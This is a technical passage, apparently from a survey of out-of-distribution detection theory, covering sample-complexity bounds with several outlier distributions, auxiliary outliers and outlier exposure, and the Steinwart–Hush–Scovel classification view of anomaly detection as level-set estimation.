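Some users can list the kinds of outliers they expect. A factory might know five ways its parts go wrong and keep photographs of each. In this setting, the test outliers come from one of $k$ distributions $P_1, \dots, P_k$, or from a mixture of them. The learner has samples from all $k$ as well as from $P_{\text{in}}$, but it isn't told which outlier distribution will appear in use, or how often.

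Fang and colleagues study a different finite setting. Their domain space contains finitely many ID distributions but may contain infinitely many outlier distributions, and their learner sees only ID samples. Here there are finitely many outlier distributions, the learner sees samples from all of them, and the ID distribution can be any that the hypothesis class can handle.

### One detector that separates every source

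We call each of the $k+1$ distributions a source. A detector's error rate on $P_{\text{in}}$ is its false-alarm rate, and its error rate on $P_i$ is its miss rate $\text{Miss}_i$. In the realizable case, some detector in the class $H$ has an error rate of zero on every source. The learner draws $n$ samples from each source and outputs any detector in $H$ that makes no errors on these samples.

If $H$ is finite, the earlier calculation needs only one change. It now has to rule out that a detector gets through any source's sample without an error although its error rate on that source exceeds $\varepsilon$. There are at most $(k+1)|H|$ pairs of a detector and a source, so $(k+1)|H|$ takes the place of $|H|$, and a sufficient sample size for each source is

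$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{(k+1)|H|}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every detector consistent with all the samples then has a false-alarm rate of at most $\varepsilon$ and a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on each outlier distribution. For 1,000 detectors, $k = 5$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound is 234 samples from each of the six sources, or 1,404 in total.

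This result follows directly from the standard PAC argument for finite classes, and a closer count improves it slightly. A detector that fails on several sources must fit all of their samples to be selected, so the argument needs to count it only once, for any source where it fails. This removes the factor $k+1$, so 199 samples per source are enough regardless of the number of sources.

The tolerances can also differ between sources. Under the first bound, keeping false alarms below 1% and misses below 5% requires 1,170 ID samples but still only 234 from each outlier distribution.

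The guarantee extends to every mixture of the $k$ distributions. If a share $w_i$ of the outliers comes from $P_i$, the miss rate on the mixture is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\text{Miss}_i(h) \le \max_i \text{Miss}_i(h) \le \varepsilon.$$

Covering all mixtures of the outlier distributions takes no extra samples, even though there are infinitely many. The guarantee holds even if the weights change from day to day or are chosen by an opponent who has seen the detector, as long as each outlier is still a random draw from its distribution. It does not cover an opponent who picks individual images. As in any realizable case, the guarantee holds whatever the share of outliers.

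### Pooling the outliers

The factory may have put all its photographs of defects into one folder. If the folder is a sample from the equal mixture of the $k$ distributions, the miss rate on that mixture is the average of the $k$ separate miss rates. With $k = 5$, a detector with a 5% miss rate on the mixture could miss 25% of one kind of defect and none of the others. To guarantee a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, the learner has to reach $\varepsilon/k$ on the mixture, which is 1% for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ in this example.

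Even with the stricter target, pooling takes about as many outliers as sampling each source separately. The standard bound for two samples, one ID and one pooled, gives 1,060 pooled outliers, compared with 1,170 for five separate samples of 234. Each source supplies about a fifth of the outliers in both cases.

The bound is much higher for an unbalanced pool, so even a large collection can give almost no guarantee for rare kinds of defect. If one kind makes up only 1% of the folder, keeping its miss rate to 5% requires a pooled miss rate of 0.05%, and the bound rises to 21,194 outliers.

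### Combining one detector per outlier distribution

Sometimes each $P_i$ has a detector in $H$ that separates it from $P_{\text{in}}$, but no single detector in $H$ separates $P_{\text{in}}$ from the whole family. Suppose one kind of defect makes parts too bright, another makes them too dark, and each detector in $H$ flags either all parts above some brightness or all parts below it. No single detector separates normal parts from both kinds of defect, but two detectors together do.

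The learner can train one detector $h_i$ for each $P_i$ and accept an input only if all $k$ detectors accept it. An outlier from $P_i$ is missed only if $h_i$ accepts it, so the combined miss rate on $P_i$ is no higher than that of $h_i$. The false-alarm rates can add up, so each detector needs a rate of at most $\varepsilon/k$ to guarantee a total of at most $\varepsilon$. In the example with 1,000 detectors and $k = 5$, this takes 1,170 ID samples and 234 from each outlier distribution. The extra samples are all ID samples, which are usually the easiest to get. However, the combined detector may not belong to $H$.

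### Infinite classes and the cost of equal samples

For a class of VC dimension $d$, the standard realizable bound, which Nguyễn and Zakynthinou (2018), in *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning*, use as their starting point, replaces $\ln|H|$ with $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Applying it to each source with failure probability $\delta/(k+1)$ gives a sufficient sample size of

$$n = \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\left(d\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{k+1}{\delta}\right)$$

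from each source, where $C$ is a constant. This too is a direct consequence of the single-distribution theorem. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, going from 5 outlier distributions to 50 raises the sample size per source by only about 6%. The total still grows roughly in proportion to $dk$, because the learner pays the cost of the class again for every source.

Theorems from multi-distribution learning show that a learner can avoid most of this overhead if it can go back for more samples. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) introduced this setting in the realizable case. The learner can sample from several labeled distributions and must find one classifier with a low error rate on each of them. Detection is a special case in which every sample from $P_{\text{in}}$ has the label 1 and every sample from an outlier distribution has the label 0.

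*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) compares the known sample complexities of learning from $k$ distributions. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so its numbers are useful only for comparison.

| Case | Same sample from each source | Adaptive sampling | Both at d = 100, k = 20, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | dk/ε | (d + k)/ε | 40,000 and 2,400 |
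| Agnostic | dk/ε² | (d + k)/ε² | 800,000 and 48,000 |

Equal sampling is wasteful because one source may be much harder than the rest, and a learner that doesn't know which one has to sample every source as if it were the hardest. An adaptive learner finds out which sources are hard as it trains. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou's first algorithm starts by giving all sources equal weight. In each round, it trains a classifier on the weighted mixture, tests it on a small fresh sample from each source, and doubles the weight of every source where the classifier did badly. After about $5\log_2 k$ rounds, it outputs the majority vote of all the classifiers. Only the number of training samples grows with $d$, and the algorithm draws those samples from the mixture rather than from each source separately.

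The vote works because, for each source, at least 60% of the classifiers have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon/6$. The vote is wrong on an input only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong. Even if all the poor classifiers are wrong, at least a sixth of the good ones must be wrong too. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

The factory would have to collect new photographs between rounds, which may be slow. Haghtalab and colleagues show that in the realizable case three rounds are enough to reduce the main term from $dk/\varepsilon$ to about $d\sqrt{k}/\varepsilon$. The upper bounds apply directly to detection, but the matching lower bounds don't, because they allow both labels within one source, and detection might be easier for some classes.

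### When every detector makes errors

In the agnostic case, any number of samples from every member of the family may not be enough. Let $R_i^\alpha$ be the risk when the outliers come from $P_i$, with $\alpha$ known. The learner has to output one detector before it knows $i$, so it can have low excess risk for every $i$ only if some detector is close to optimal for all $k$ risks $R_i^\alpha$. This is a form of compatibility, the requirement that one detector suit all domains that give the learner the same training data. The earlier example with outliers at $a$ or at $b$ violates this requirement, which is why seeing both kinds of outlier didn't help there.

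If such a detector exists, a learner can find one nearly as good using only standard bounds. Suppose some detector has an excess risk of at most $\gamma$ for every $i$, and the samples are large enough to estimate every $R_i^\alpha(h)$ to within $t$. Each estimated excess risk is then off by at most $2t$. If the learner chooses the detector whose largest estimated excess risk is smallest, that detector's true excess risk is at most $\gamma + 4t$ for every $i$. The same bound holds for mixtures, because the lowest risk on a mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest risks on its members.

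Overlap can make this expensive even when the same detector is best for every member. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study sources with random label errors that share one best classifier. With a single source and a constant noise rate below one half, learning takes about $d/\varepsilon$ samples, almost as if there were no noise. With $k$ sources and 25% noise, they prove that every learner needs at least on the order of

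$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + k\min\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

samples. The second term is the cost of checking each source, since telling an error rate of 25% from one of $25\% + \varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. For detection, one can treat an equal mixture of $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_i$ as a source, and overlap then acts as label noise. The lower bound is for classification in general, so it suggests a similar cost for detection but doesn't prove one.

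### Minimizing the worst miss rate

A learner can always aim for a different goal, which doesn't require one detector to be nearly optimal for every member. It keeps the false-alarm rate below a ceiling $c$ and minimizes the worst miss rate over the family:

$$V = \min_{h \in H,\ \text{FA}(h) \le c}\ \max_{i}\ \text{Miss}_i(h).$$

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes a similar approach in classical hypothesis testing with many alternatives. A detector that attains $V$ misses at most a fraction $V$ of the outliers from any mixture of the outlier distributions, because the miss rate is linear in the outlier distribution.

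The learner can follow the same Neyman–Pearson procedure as for a single outlier distribution, but minimize the worst of the $k$ estimated miss rates. With $n$ samples from each source, the margin that it allows above the ceiling becomes

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(k+1)|H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the false-alarm rate is then at most $c + 2s$ and the worst miss rate is at most $V + 2s$. For 1,000 detectors, $k = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping these rates within 5 percentage points above $c$ and $V$, respectively, takes 9,911 samples from each source, compared with 234 in the realizable case.

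The published agnostic theorems have a slightly different goal, which is to minimize the largest error rate over all sources, including $P_{\text{in}}$. By this measure, a detector with 12% false alarms and 12% misses is better than one with 1% false alarms and 13% misses. A user who needs a strict limit on false alarms therefore can't apply these theorems unchanged.

Many of the adaptive methods also output a randomized classifier, which picks one of its trained classifiers at random for each input. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) calls this somewhat unsatisfactory and studies deterministic replacements. The randomness could matter a great deal in detection, because someone can submit the same outlier repeatedly. If an outlier has a 30% chance of acceptance and the classifier makes a fresh random choice each time, five submissions give it an 83% chance of being accepted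 at least once.

A low worst miss rate says little about how well the detector does on the outliers that actually appear. Suppose two detectors both have a 5% false-alarm rate and these miss rates on three kinds of defect:

| Detector | Scratches | Dents | Discoloration | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| B | 18% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 22% |

B is best under the worst-case goal because it misses at most 22% of defects in any mixture. But if nearly all the defects are scratches, B misses about nine times as many as A. B is the better choice only if the user has little idea of the mixture or must avoid doing badly on any kind of defect.

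One very hard member can make the goal useless. If someone misfiles a batch of sound parts with distribution $P_{\text{in}}$ as a sixth kind of defect, no detector can do better than chance on it, as in the single-point example. With a 5% ceiling, flagging 5% of all inputs at random then achieves the optimal worst miss rate, even though it catches only 5% of the real defects. For this reason, classical tests usually consider only alternatives at some minimum distance from the null hypothesis.

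The learner can instead take each source's miss rate, subtract the lowest miss rate attainable on that source under the same false-alarm ceiling, and minimize the largest difference. The mislabeled batch then has almost no influence, because every detector that uses the full 5% false-alarm allowance does equally well on it. Removing the batch from the family would also work, but if a real kind of defect were removed because it is hard to detect, the user would have no guarantee when it appears.

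## Samples from some outlier distributions when others appear at test time

A factory that has photographs of five kinds of defect may later produce a sixth. The learner then has samples from $P_{\text{in}}$ and auxiliary outliers from $P_{\text{aux}}$, but the test outliers come from a distribution $P_{\text{out}}$ that it has never sampled. Some benchmarks create this situation on purpose. For example, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* trains models on near outliers and tests them on far ones, and vice versa.

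Suppose two domains share $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$ and differ only in $P_{\text{out}}$. The training data have the same distribution in both domains, so the learner behaves the same way and one detector has to work for both. More samples don't help, because they only give more information about $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$.

The same reasoning gives a necessary condition for any $k$ such domains. Let $R_i^\alpha$ be the risk in domain $i$, with $\alpha$ known, and suppose that in each domain the learner's excess risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The chance that its output fails in at least one of the domains is at most $k\delta$. If $\delta < 1/k$, this chance is below one, so some possible output succeeds in all of them. Learning is therefore possible only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a single detector $h \in H$ with

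$$R_i^\alpha(h) \le \inf_{h' \in H} R_i^\alpha(h') + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

Fang and colleagues state a similar condition, which they call compatibility, for learners that see only ID samples. Their theory doesn't cover auxiliary samples, so this version depends on the short argument above.

The argument works only for finitely many domains. Suppose every ID input is 0, the test outliers all sit at one unknown positive integer, and each detector in $H$ accepts 0 and exactly one positive integer. Each detector fails in the domain where the outliers sit at the positive integer it accepts, so none works in every domain. But a learner that picks the accepted integer uniformly at random from 1 to 100 fails with probability at most 1% in any given domain, and a wider range lowers that probability further. Fang and colleagues state their condition for all domains with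 a common ID distribution at once, even infinitely many, which is more than a learner that can choose at random needs.

Auxiliary samples make the condition easier to meet because they shrink the set of domains that the learner can't tell apart. One detector then has to suit only the domains that share both $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{aux}}$, rather than every domain with the same $P_{\text{in}}$, as it would with ID samples only. This helps only if $P_{\text{aux}}$ constrains $P_{\text{out}}$ within the domain space.

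### Outliers on one side of an interval

Let inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let $H$ contain all intervals, each of which accepts the inputs inside it. ID data are uniform on $[0.4, 0.6]$, auxiliary outliers on $[0.8, 1]$, and test outliers on $[0, 0.2]$. The interval $[0.4, 0.6]$ makes no errors on these three distributions, so the problem is realizable.

The interval $[0, 0.7]$ also fits all the training data, but it misses every test outlier. A sensible learner could easily choose it. For example, a rule that puts each boundary halfway between the ID data and the nearest outliers would set the upper boundary near 0.7, and could extend the interval down to 0 because there are no outliers below the ID data. More auxiliary outliers wouldn't change this, because they would all lie above 0.8.

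A detector that flags everything outside the smallest interval containing all the ID samples misses no test outliers. Its expected false-alarm rate after $n$ samples is the probability that it flags one more ID input. This happens exactly when the new input is the smallest or largest of the $n+1$ draws, which has probability $2/(n+1)$. With 99 samples, the expected rate is 2%, and the actual rate is below 5% with probability about 96%.

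This detector makes no use of the auxiliary outliers. A general procedure by Garov and Chaudhuri helps to show when they would matter. For a set $S$ of ID samples, it considers every domain whose ID support contains $S$ and accepts only the inputs that lie outside the outlier support in all of these domains. It therefore never accepts an outlier, provided that the true domain belongs to the domain space. Their procedure has no auxiliary samples, but a natural extension to a set $Z$ of them is

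$$\mathcal{B}(S, Z) = \bigcap_{\substack{S \subseteq \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{in}} \\ Z \subseteq \operatorname{supp} P_{\text{aux}}}} (\operatorname{supp} P_{\text{out}})^c,$$

where the intersection runs over the domains that fit both samples. Fewer domains fit both than fit $S$ alone, so the accepted set can only grow. The false-alarm rate can then fall while the miss rate stays at zero. In the interval example, however, if test outliers can lie anywhere outside the ID interval, an auxiliary outlier at 0.9 doesn't make the region just below the ID samples any safer. The procedure returns the smallest interval with or without $Z$.

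Suppose the user now assumes that auxiliary and test outliers always lie on the same side of the ID data. One auxiliary outlier at 0.9 then rules out every domain with outliers below the ID interval, so the procedure accepts everything from 0 to the largest ID sample. If the assumption holds, this halves the expected false-alarm rate to $1/(n+1)$, or 1% with 99 samples. In the example the assumption is false, so the detector misses every test outlier.

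### What one outlier implies about others

How much a learner can infer from one outlier depends on the hypothesis class. Suppose the learner always picks a detector that makes no training errors. If every such detector flags an input, the learner will flag it too, even if no auxiliary outlier was near it. The learner's miss rate is therefore at most the share of test outliers that at least one such detector fails to flag.

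If each detector in the class accepts all of $[0,1]$ except one point, a single outlier identifies the detector. If detectors can accept any subset of $[0,1]$, an outlier at 0.9 shows only that 0.9 is an outlier. Most useful classes lie between these extremes. If detectors accept intervals and the ID samples lie below 0.9, the same outlier implies that everything above 0.9 is also an outlier, but implies nothing about inputs below the ID samples.

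Swapping the training and test outliers can also change how hard the problem is. Suppose the ID data lie on $[0.4, 0.6]$ and the detector accepts points inside an interval. If the training outliers are near, at 0.35 and 0.65, every interval that fits the data excludes all more distant outliers. If they are far, at 0.05 and 0.95, the interval $[0.1, 0.9]$ fits the data but accepts all the near outliers. If a network's features had this simple geometry, training on near outliers and testing on far ones would be much easier than the reverse.

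With a smaller class, the learner can infer more from the same data, but its inferences may be wrong. If the class contains only thresholds, which accept everything up to some value $t$, the learner may choose $t = 0.7$ from the same training data and again miss every test outlier. Its excess risk at $\alpha = 1/2$ is still zero, because no threshold can flag the outliers near 0 without also flagging the ID data above them. The table compares this result with those for richer classes.

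| Hypothesis class | Learner's detector | False-alarm rate | Miss rate on test outliers | Excess risk at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Accepts everything up to 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Intervals | Accepts 0 to 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Intervals | Smallest interval around 99 ID samples | 2% (expected) | 0% | 1% (expected) |
| All subsets | Accepts everything except the auxiliary outliers seen | 0% | 100% | 50% |

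The top two rows describe the same detector, and its excess risk differs between them only because the class of intervals contains a perfect detector and the class of thresholds doesn't. A guarantee of low excess risk therefore ensures good detection only if $H$ contains a good detector for the unseen outliers, which auxiliary samples can't confirm.

### Collections that cover the test outliers

An ordinary guarantee is available when the auxiliary outliers cover the test outliers. If the density of $P_{\text{out}}$ is nowhere more than $B$ times that of $P_{\text{aux}}$, then every detector satisfies

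$$P_{\text{out}}(h(x)=1) \le B \cdot P_{\text{aux}}(h(x)=1).$$

The balanced folder of $k$ kinds of defect is a special case with $B = k$, and its stricter target of $\varepsilon/k$ for the pooled miss rate becomes $\varepsilon/B$ here. In the interval example, no finite $B$ exists because $P_{\text{aux}}$ puts no probability on the region where the test outliers lie. Spreading artificial outliers over the whole input space is one way to avoid such gaps.

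A theorem in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) compares an ordinary auxiliary outlier set with a more diverse one whose support contains the ordinary set's. A detector that performs well on the diverse set also performs well on the ordinary one, so the diverse set leaves fewer detectors to choose from. By the theorem, if training succeeds, the upper bound on the detector's error is no larger with the diverse set. This falls short of a learnability result because it doesn't guarantee that either bound is small. It also compares only upper bounds, so the actual error could still be higher with the diverse set.

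In the interval example, the benefit of adding outliers depends on where they lie. Extending the auxiliary outliers from $[0.8, 1]$ to $[0.7, 1]$ makes them more diverse, but the interval $[0, 0.65]$ still fits the training data and misses every test outlier. Adding enough outliers from $[0, 0.1]$ helps far more, because any interval that fits the data then has to start at about 0.1 or higher, so it misses at most about half of the test outliers. The halfway rule would start the interval near 0.25 and miss none.

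### Outliers close to the boundary

Auxiliary outliers can also reduce the amount of ID data needed. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, analyze ID data from a Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Their detectors accept a ball and flag everything outside it. In high dimensions, most ID inputs lie at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from $\mu$. Test outliers can have any distribution that puts almost all its mass farther than $\sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma$ from $\mu$, where $\gamma$ sets the margin. (In the full result, an adversary can also perturb each outlier slightly, so the outliers have to start a little farther out.)

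A ball centered at $\mu$ with radius $\sigma\sqrt{d} + \sigma\gamma$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $e^{-c\gamma^2}$, for some constant $c$, and misses almost no outliers. The learner therefore only needs to estimate $\mu$ to within about $\sigma\gamma$. The average of $n$ ID samples is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ from $\mu$, so about $d/\gamma^2$ samples suffice when $\gamma$ is at least 1.

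Now suppose the auxiliary outliers are spread over an entire sphere around $\mu$, just outside the ID data. The learner can use about $d/\gamma^4$ ID samples to locate $\mu$ to within $\sigma\gamma^2$. It then searches that neighborhood for the center of a ball that is slightly smaller than the sphere and contains no auxiliary outliers. A ball whose center is too far from $\mu$ extends past the sphere on one side and contains some of them.

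For $d = 10{,}000$ and $\gamma = d^{1/8} \approx 3.2$, this reduces the number of ID samples from about 1,000 to about 100, leaving out constants and logarithms. But the learner may need an enormous number of auxiliary outliers. The number that the proof shows is sufficient grows like $e^{C\gamma^4}$ for a constant $C$, and here $\gamma^4 = 100$, so even $C = 1$ would give about $10^{43}$. Far fewer suffice if the outliers are uniform on the sphere, because the learner can average them to find the center.

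Real collections also contain outliers that are too easy and some images that are actually ID data. Chen and colleagues model such a collection as a mixture in which a small share $\nu$ comes from the sphere, another share $\nu$ from $P_{\text{in}}$, and the rest from a very wide Gaussian. The obvious outliers from the Gaussian lie outside almost every candidate ball, so they don't help identify the better center and, on their own, would mainly dilute the useful outliers. The ID inputs lie inside the correct ball and count as errors against it, which can make a wrong center score better. Chen and colleagues argue informally that the search for a center no longer works on this mixture, but they don't prove a lower bound.

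The proposed remedy is outlier mining. The learner keeps only the auxiliary samples whose distance from the ID average falls within a band around the sphere's radius, then searches as before. About $d/\gamma^4$ ID samples are again enough. If the useful outliers are uniform on the sphere, about $d/(\nu^2\gamma^2)$ auxiliary samples suffice, or 100,000 in the example with $\nu = 0.1$. The theorem shows only that suitable limits for the band exist, so a user would need a rough idea of the radius to set them.

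The auxiliary and test outliers can have entirely different distributions in this example because the center determines the whole ball. But the learner could also find the center from enough ID samples alone. So the auxiliary outliers reduce the number of ID samples the learner needs, but they don't make an unlearnable problem learnable here.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with neural networks. At each training epoch, they ranked a large random sample from 80 Million Tiny Images by how strongly the current network rated each image as an outlier. They skipped a fraction of the hardest images and trained on the next quarter of the sample. The table gives the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over six sets of test outliers. Each column is an ID dataset, and SVHN contains images of house numbers.

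| Hardest outliers skipped | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 12.5% | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 50% | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 75% | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

On SVHN, the hardest outliers worked best. On CIFAR, skipping the hardest eighth gave the lowest miss rate. The CIFAR images came from Tiny Images, and even after Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, some of the remaining images closely resembled the ID data. On all three datasets, training on the easiest quarter was worse than skipping the hardest eighth. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

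### Outlier exposure against unfamiliar outliers

A large neural network can fit the same training data in many ways, and there is little theory to predict which one training will find. We therefore mostly need experiments to learn whether training on some outliers helps detect others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using images from the TIN-597 collection as auxiliary outliers. They tested detection on six datasets with classes not in CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST.

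Outlier exposure improved detection on most of these datasets, but not on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST differs too much from natural images. In the interval example, distant outliers would be the easiest to detect once the learner had trained on nearer ones on both sides. The network evidently doesn't generalize from its training outliers so simply.

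Li and colleagues also measured classification accuracy under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. They tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on pictures of the same classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on these images, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They attribute the drop to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. The detection risk doesn't include this drop in accuracy. Under that risk, a blurred truck from a new camera is an outlier if the distribution it comes from differs from $P_{\text{in}}$, although a user might well prefer the network to recognize the truck.

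Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with a narrow set of auxiliary outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that an outlier class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those at test time. Their results with TIN-597 suggest a weaker conclusion, since that broader collection helped on most of the test datasets.

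Information about one set of outliers can even make detection of another set worse. Li and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the ID classes. They took the features from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 principal components computed from ImageNet and one outlier set, ImageNet-OOD. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plant and animal photographs considerably worse.

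## Classifying against a known background distribution

A collection of auxiliary outliers can leave gaps in the input space. A learner can avoid these gaps by drawing artificial outliers from a background distribution $\mu$ that covers the whole space, such as the uniform distribution on a box, and training a classifier to separate them from the ID data. Practitioners already used this heuristic, for example to detect network intrusions, before *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed what such a classifier learns.

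### Anomalies as inputs of low density

Their starting point is the common assumption that anomalies are not concentrated. Suppose $P_{\text{in}}$ has a density $h$ relative to $\mu$, so that $P_{\text{in}}(A) = \int_A h\,d\mu$ for every set $A$. The user chooses a level $\rho > 0$, and an input $x$ counts as an anomaly if $h(x) \le \rho$. With $\rho = 1/2$, anomalies are the inputs that are at most half as common in the ID data as in the background. The ideal detector accepts the level set $\{h > \rho\}$. (The letter $h$ follows their notation for the density, so a detector appears below as the set $A$ of inputs that it accepts.)

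To turn this into classification, label the ID data $+1$ and draws from $\mu$ $-1$, and weight the two kinds of error by $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ and $1-s = \rho/(1+\rho)$. The risk of a detector is then

$$R(A) = s\,P_{\text{in}}(A^c) + (1-s)\,\mu(A).$$

Per unit of background probability near $x$, flagging adds $s\,h(x)$ to the expected loss and accepting adds $1-s$. The best classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, therefore accepts $x$ when $s\,h(x) > 1-s$. Dividing by $s$ gives $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$, so the Bayes classifier accepts exactly the level set.

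For example, let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, $h(x) = 2x$ and $\rho = 1/2$. Then $s = 2/3$, and the boundary is where $2x = 1/2$, at $x = 1/4$. Below it lie 1/16 of the ID data, and above it lie 3/4 of the background, so the lowest possible risk (the Bayes risk) is

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4} = \frac{7}{24} \approx 29.2\%.$$

If the learner pools $n$ ID samples with $m$ artificial ones and counts errors without weighting them, it implicitly sets $\rho = m/n$. With twice as many artificial points as ID samples, $\rho$ is 2, and since $2x$ never exceeds 2, the best classifier in the example flags everything. Steinwart and colleagues therefore defend the rule of thumb only for draws from $\mu$ with the right weights, and warn that other sampling plans may perform badly.

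$R(A)$ equals the mixed risk from ordinary detection when the test outliers come from $\mu$ and make up a share $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the inputs, so the earlier guarantee for training on outliers from the test distribution also applies here. If the learner can compute $\mu(A)$ exactly, only the ID sample contributes estimation error. In that case, with 1,000 candidate detectors, $\rho = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, an ID sample of 4,340 points is enough to keep the excess risk below 0.05.

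### What a test set can measure

Statisticians traditionally score an estimate of a level set by the background probability of the region where it is wrong,

$$S(A) = \mu\big(A \,\triangle\, \{h > \rho\}\big),$$

where $\triangle$ denotes the points that belong to one set but not the other. Nobody can compute this score without knowing the level set. Steinwart and colleagues knew of no method that estimates it from a test set with guaranteed accuracy, and strongly believed that none can exist.

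A small example illustrates them. Let $\mu$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let $\rho = 1$, and let the detector accept the lower half. If $h$ is 1.001 on the lower half and 0.999 on the upper half, the detector is exactly right and $S = 0$. If the two values are swapped, it is wrong everywhere and $S = 1$. The lower half contains 50.05% of the ID data in the first case and 49.95% in the second, and 1,000 test inputs are too few to distinguish them. A larger test set doesn't solve the problem, because the two densities could be even closer.

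The risk differs by only 0.05 percentage points between these cases, and it is easy to estimate. The learner counts how many ID test inputs the detector flags, and it can compute $\mu(A)$ or estimate it from as many draws as needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 ID test inputs give the risk of a fixed detector to within 2.9 percentage points with 95% confidence when $\rho = 1/2$, and 100,000 give it to within 0.3. A user can therefore compare detectors without labeled anomalies. The test set doesn't reveal the Bayes risk, though, so a measured risk of 30% could be close to the best possible or far from it.

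The table gives both scores for four detectors in the example with $h(x) = 2x$.

| Accepted inputs | False-alarm rate | Background accepted | Risk | Excess over Bayes risk | Level-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | 6.25% | 75% | 29.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 1 | 12.25% | 65% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 0.25 to 0.95 | 16% | 70% | 34.0% | 4.8% | 5% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 25% |

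The two scores can rank detectors in opposite orders. The third detector has half the level-set error of the second but seven times the excess risk, because it flags inputs where ID data are most common. A direct calculation gives the relation between them:

$$R(A) - R^* = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\int_{A \triangle \{h>\rho\}} |h - \rho|\,d\mu,$$

where $R^*$ is the Bayes risk. A mistake costs little where $h$ is close to $\rho$.

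The paper's main theorem is that, for any sequence of detectors, the risk converges to the Bayes risk exactly when the level-set error converges to zero. If the level-set error goes to zero, the integral is over a shrinking region, so it goes to zero too. The converse follows from splitting the region of mistakes in two, using a small $t$. The part where $|h-\rho| > t$ has background probability at most $(1+\rho)(R(A)-R^*)/t$, which goes to zero with the excess risk. The rest lies where $h$ is within $t$ of $\rho$, and a small enough $t$ makes that region as small as desired.

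This last step requires the set where $h = \rho$ to have background probability zero. The theorem fails without this assumption. For example, if $P_{\text{in}} = \mu$ and $\rho = 1$, every detector has risk 1/2, so a detector that accepts everything minimizes the risk even though the level set is empty.

### How fast one error controls the other

To get an inequality instead of a limit, one has to know how much of the background has a density close to $\rho$. Steinwart and colleagues say that $h$ has $\rho$-exponent $q$ if, for some constant $C$ and all small $t$,

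$$\mu\big(|h - \rho| \le t\big) \le C\,t^q.$$

They prove that this is equivalent to the Tsybakov noise condition in classification, which limits how often the two labels are almost equally likely. Classification theorists use that condition to prove learning rates faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

The bound follows from the same split into two parts. The level-set error is at most $C t^q + (1+\rho)(R(A)-R^*)/t$, and setting $t = (R(A)-R^*)^{1/(1+q)}$ gives

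$$S(A) \le (C + 1 + \rho)\,\big(R(A) - R^*\big)^{q/(1+q)}$$

once the excess risk is small. In the example, $|2x - 1/2| \le t$ on an interval of length $t$, so $q = 1$ and the level-set error is at most proportional to the square root of the excess risk. A threshold detector with an excess risk of 1% has its boundary about 0.12 away from the right place. When the density jumps across $\rho$ without taking values near it, as it does for ID data uniform on an interval and a suitable $\rho$, $q$ is infinite and the two errors shrink in proportion. For a bounded density, the reverse inequality always holds: the excess risk is at most a constant times the level-set error.

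The risk also turns out to be an old quantity in disguise. Since the 1980s, statisticians had estimated level sets by maximizing the excess mass,

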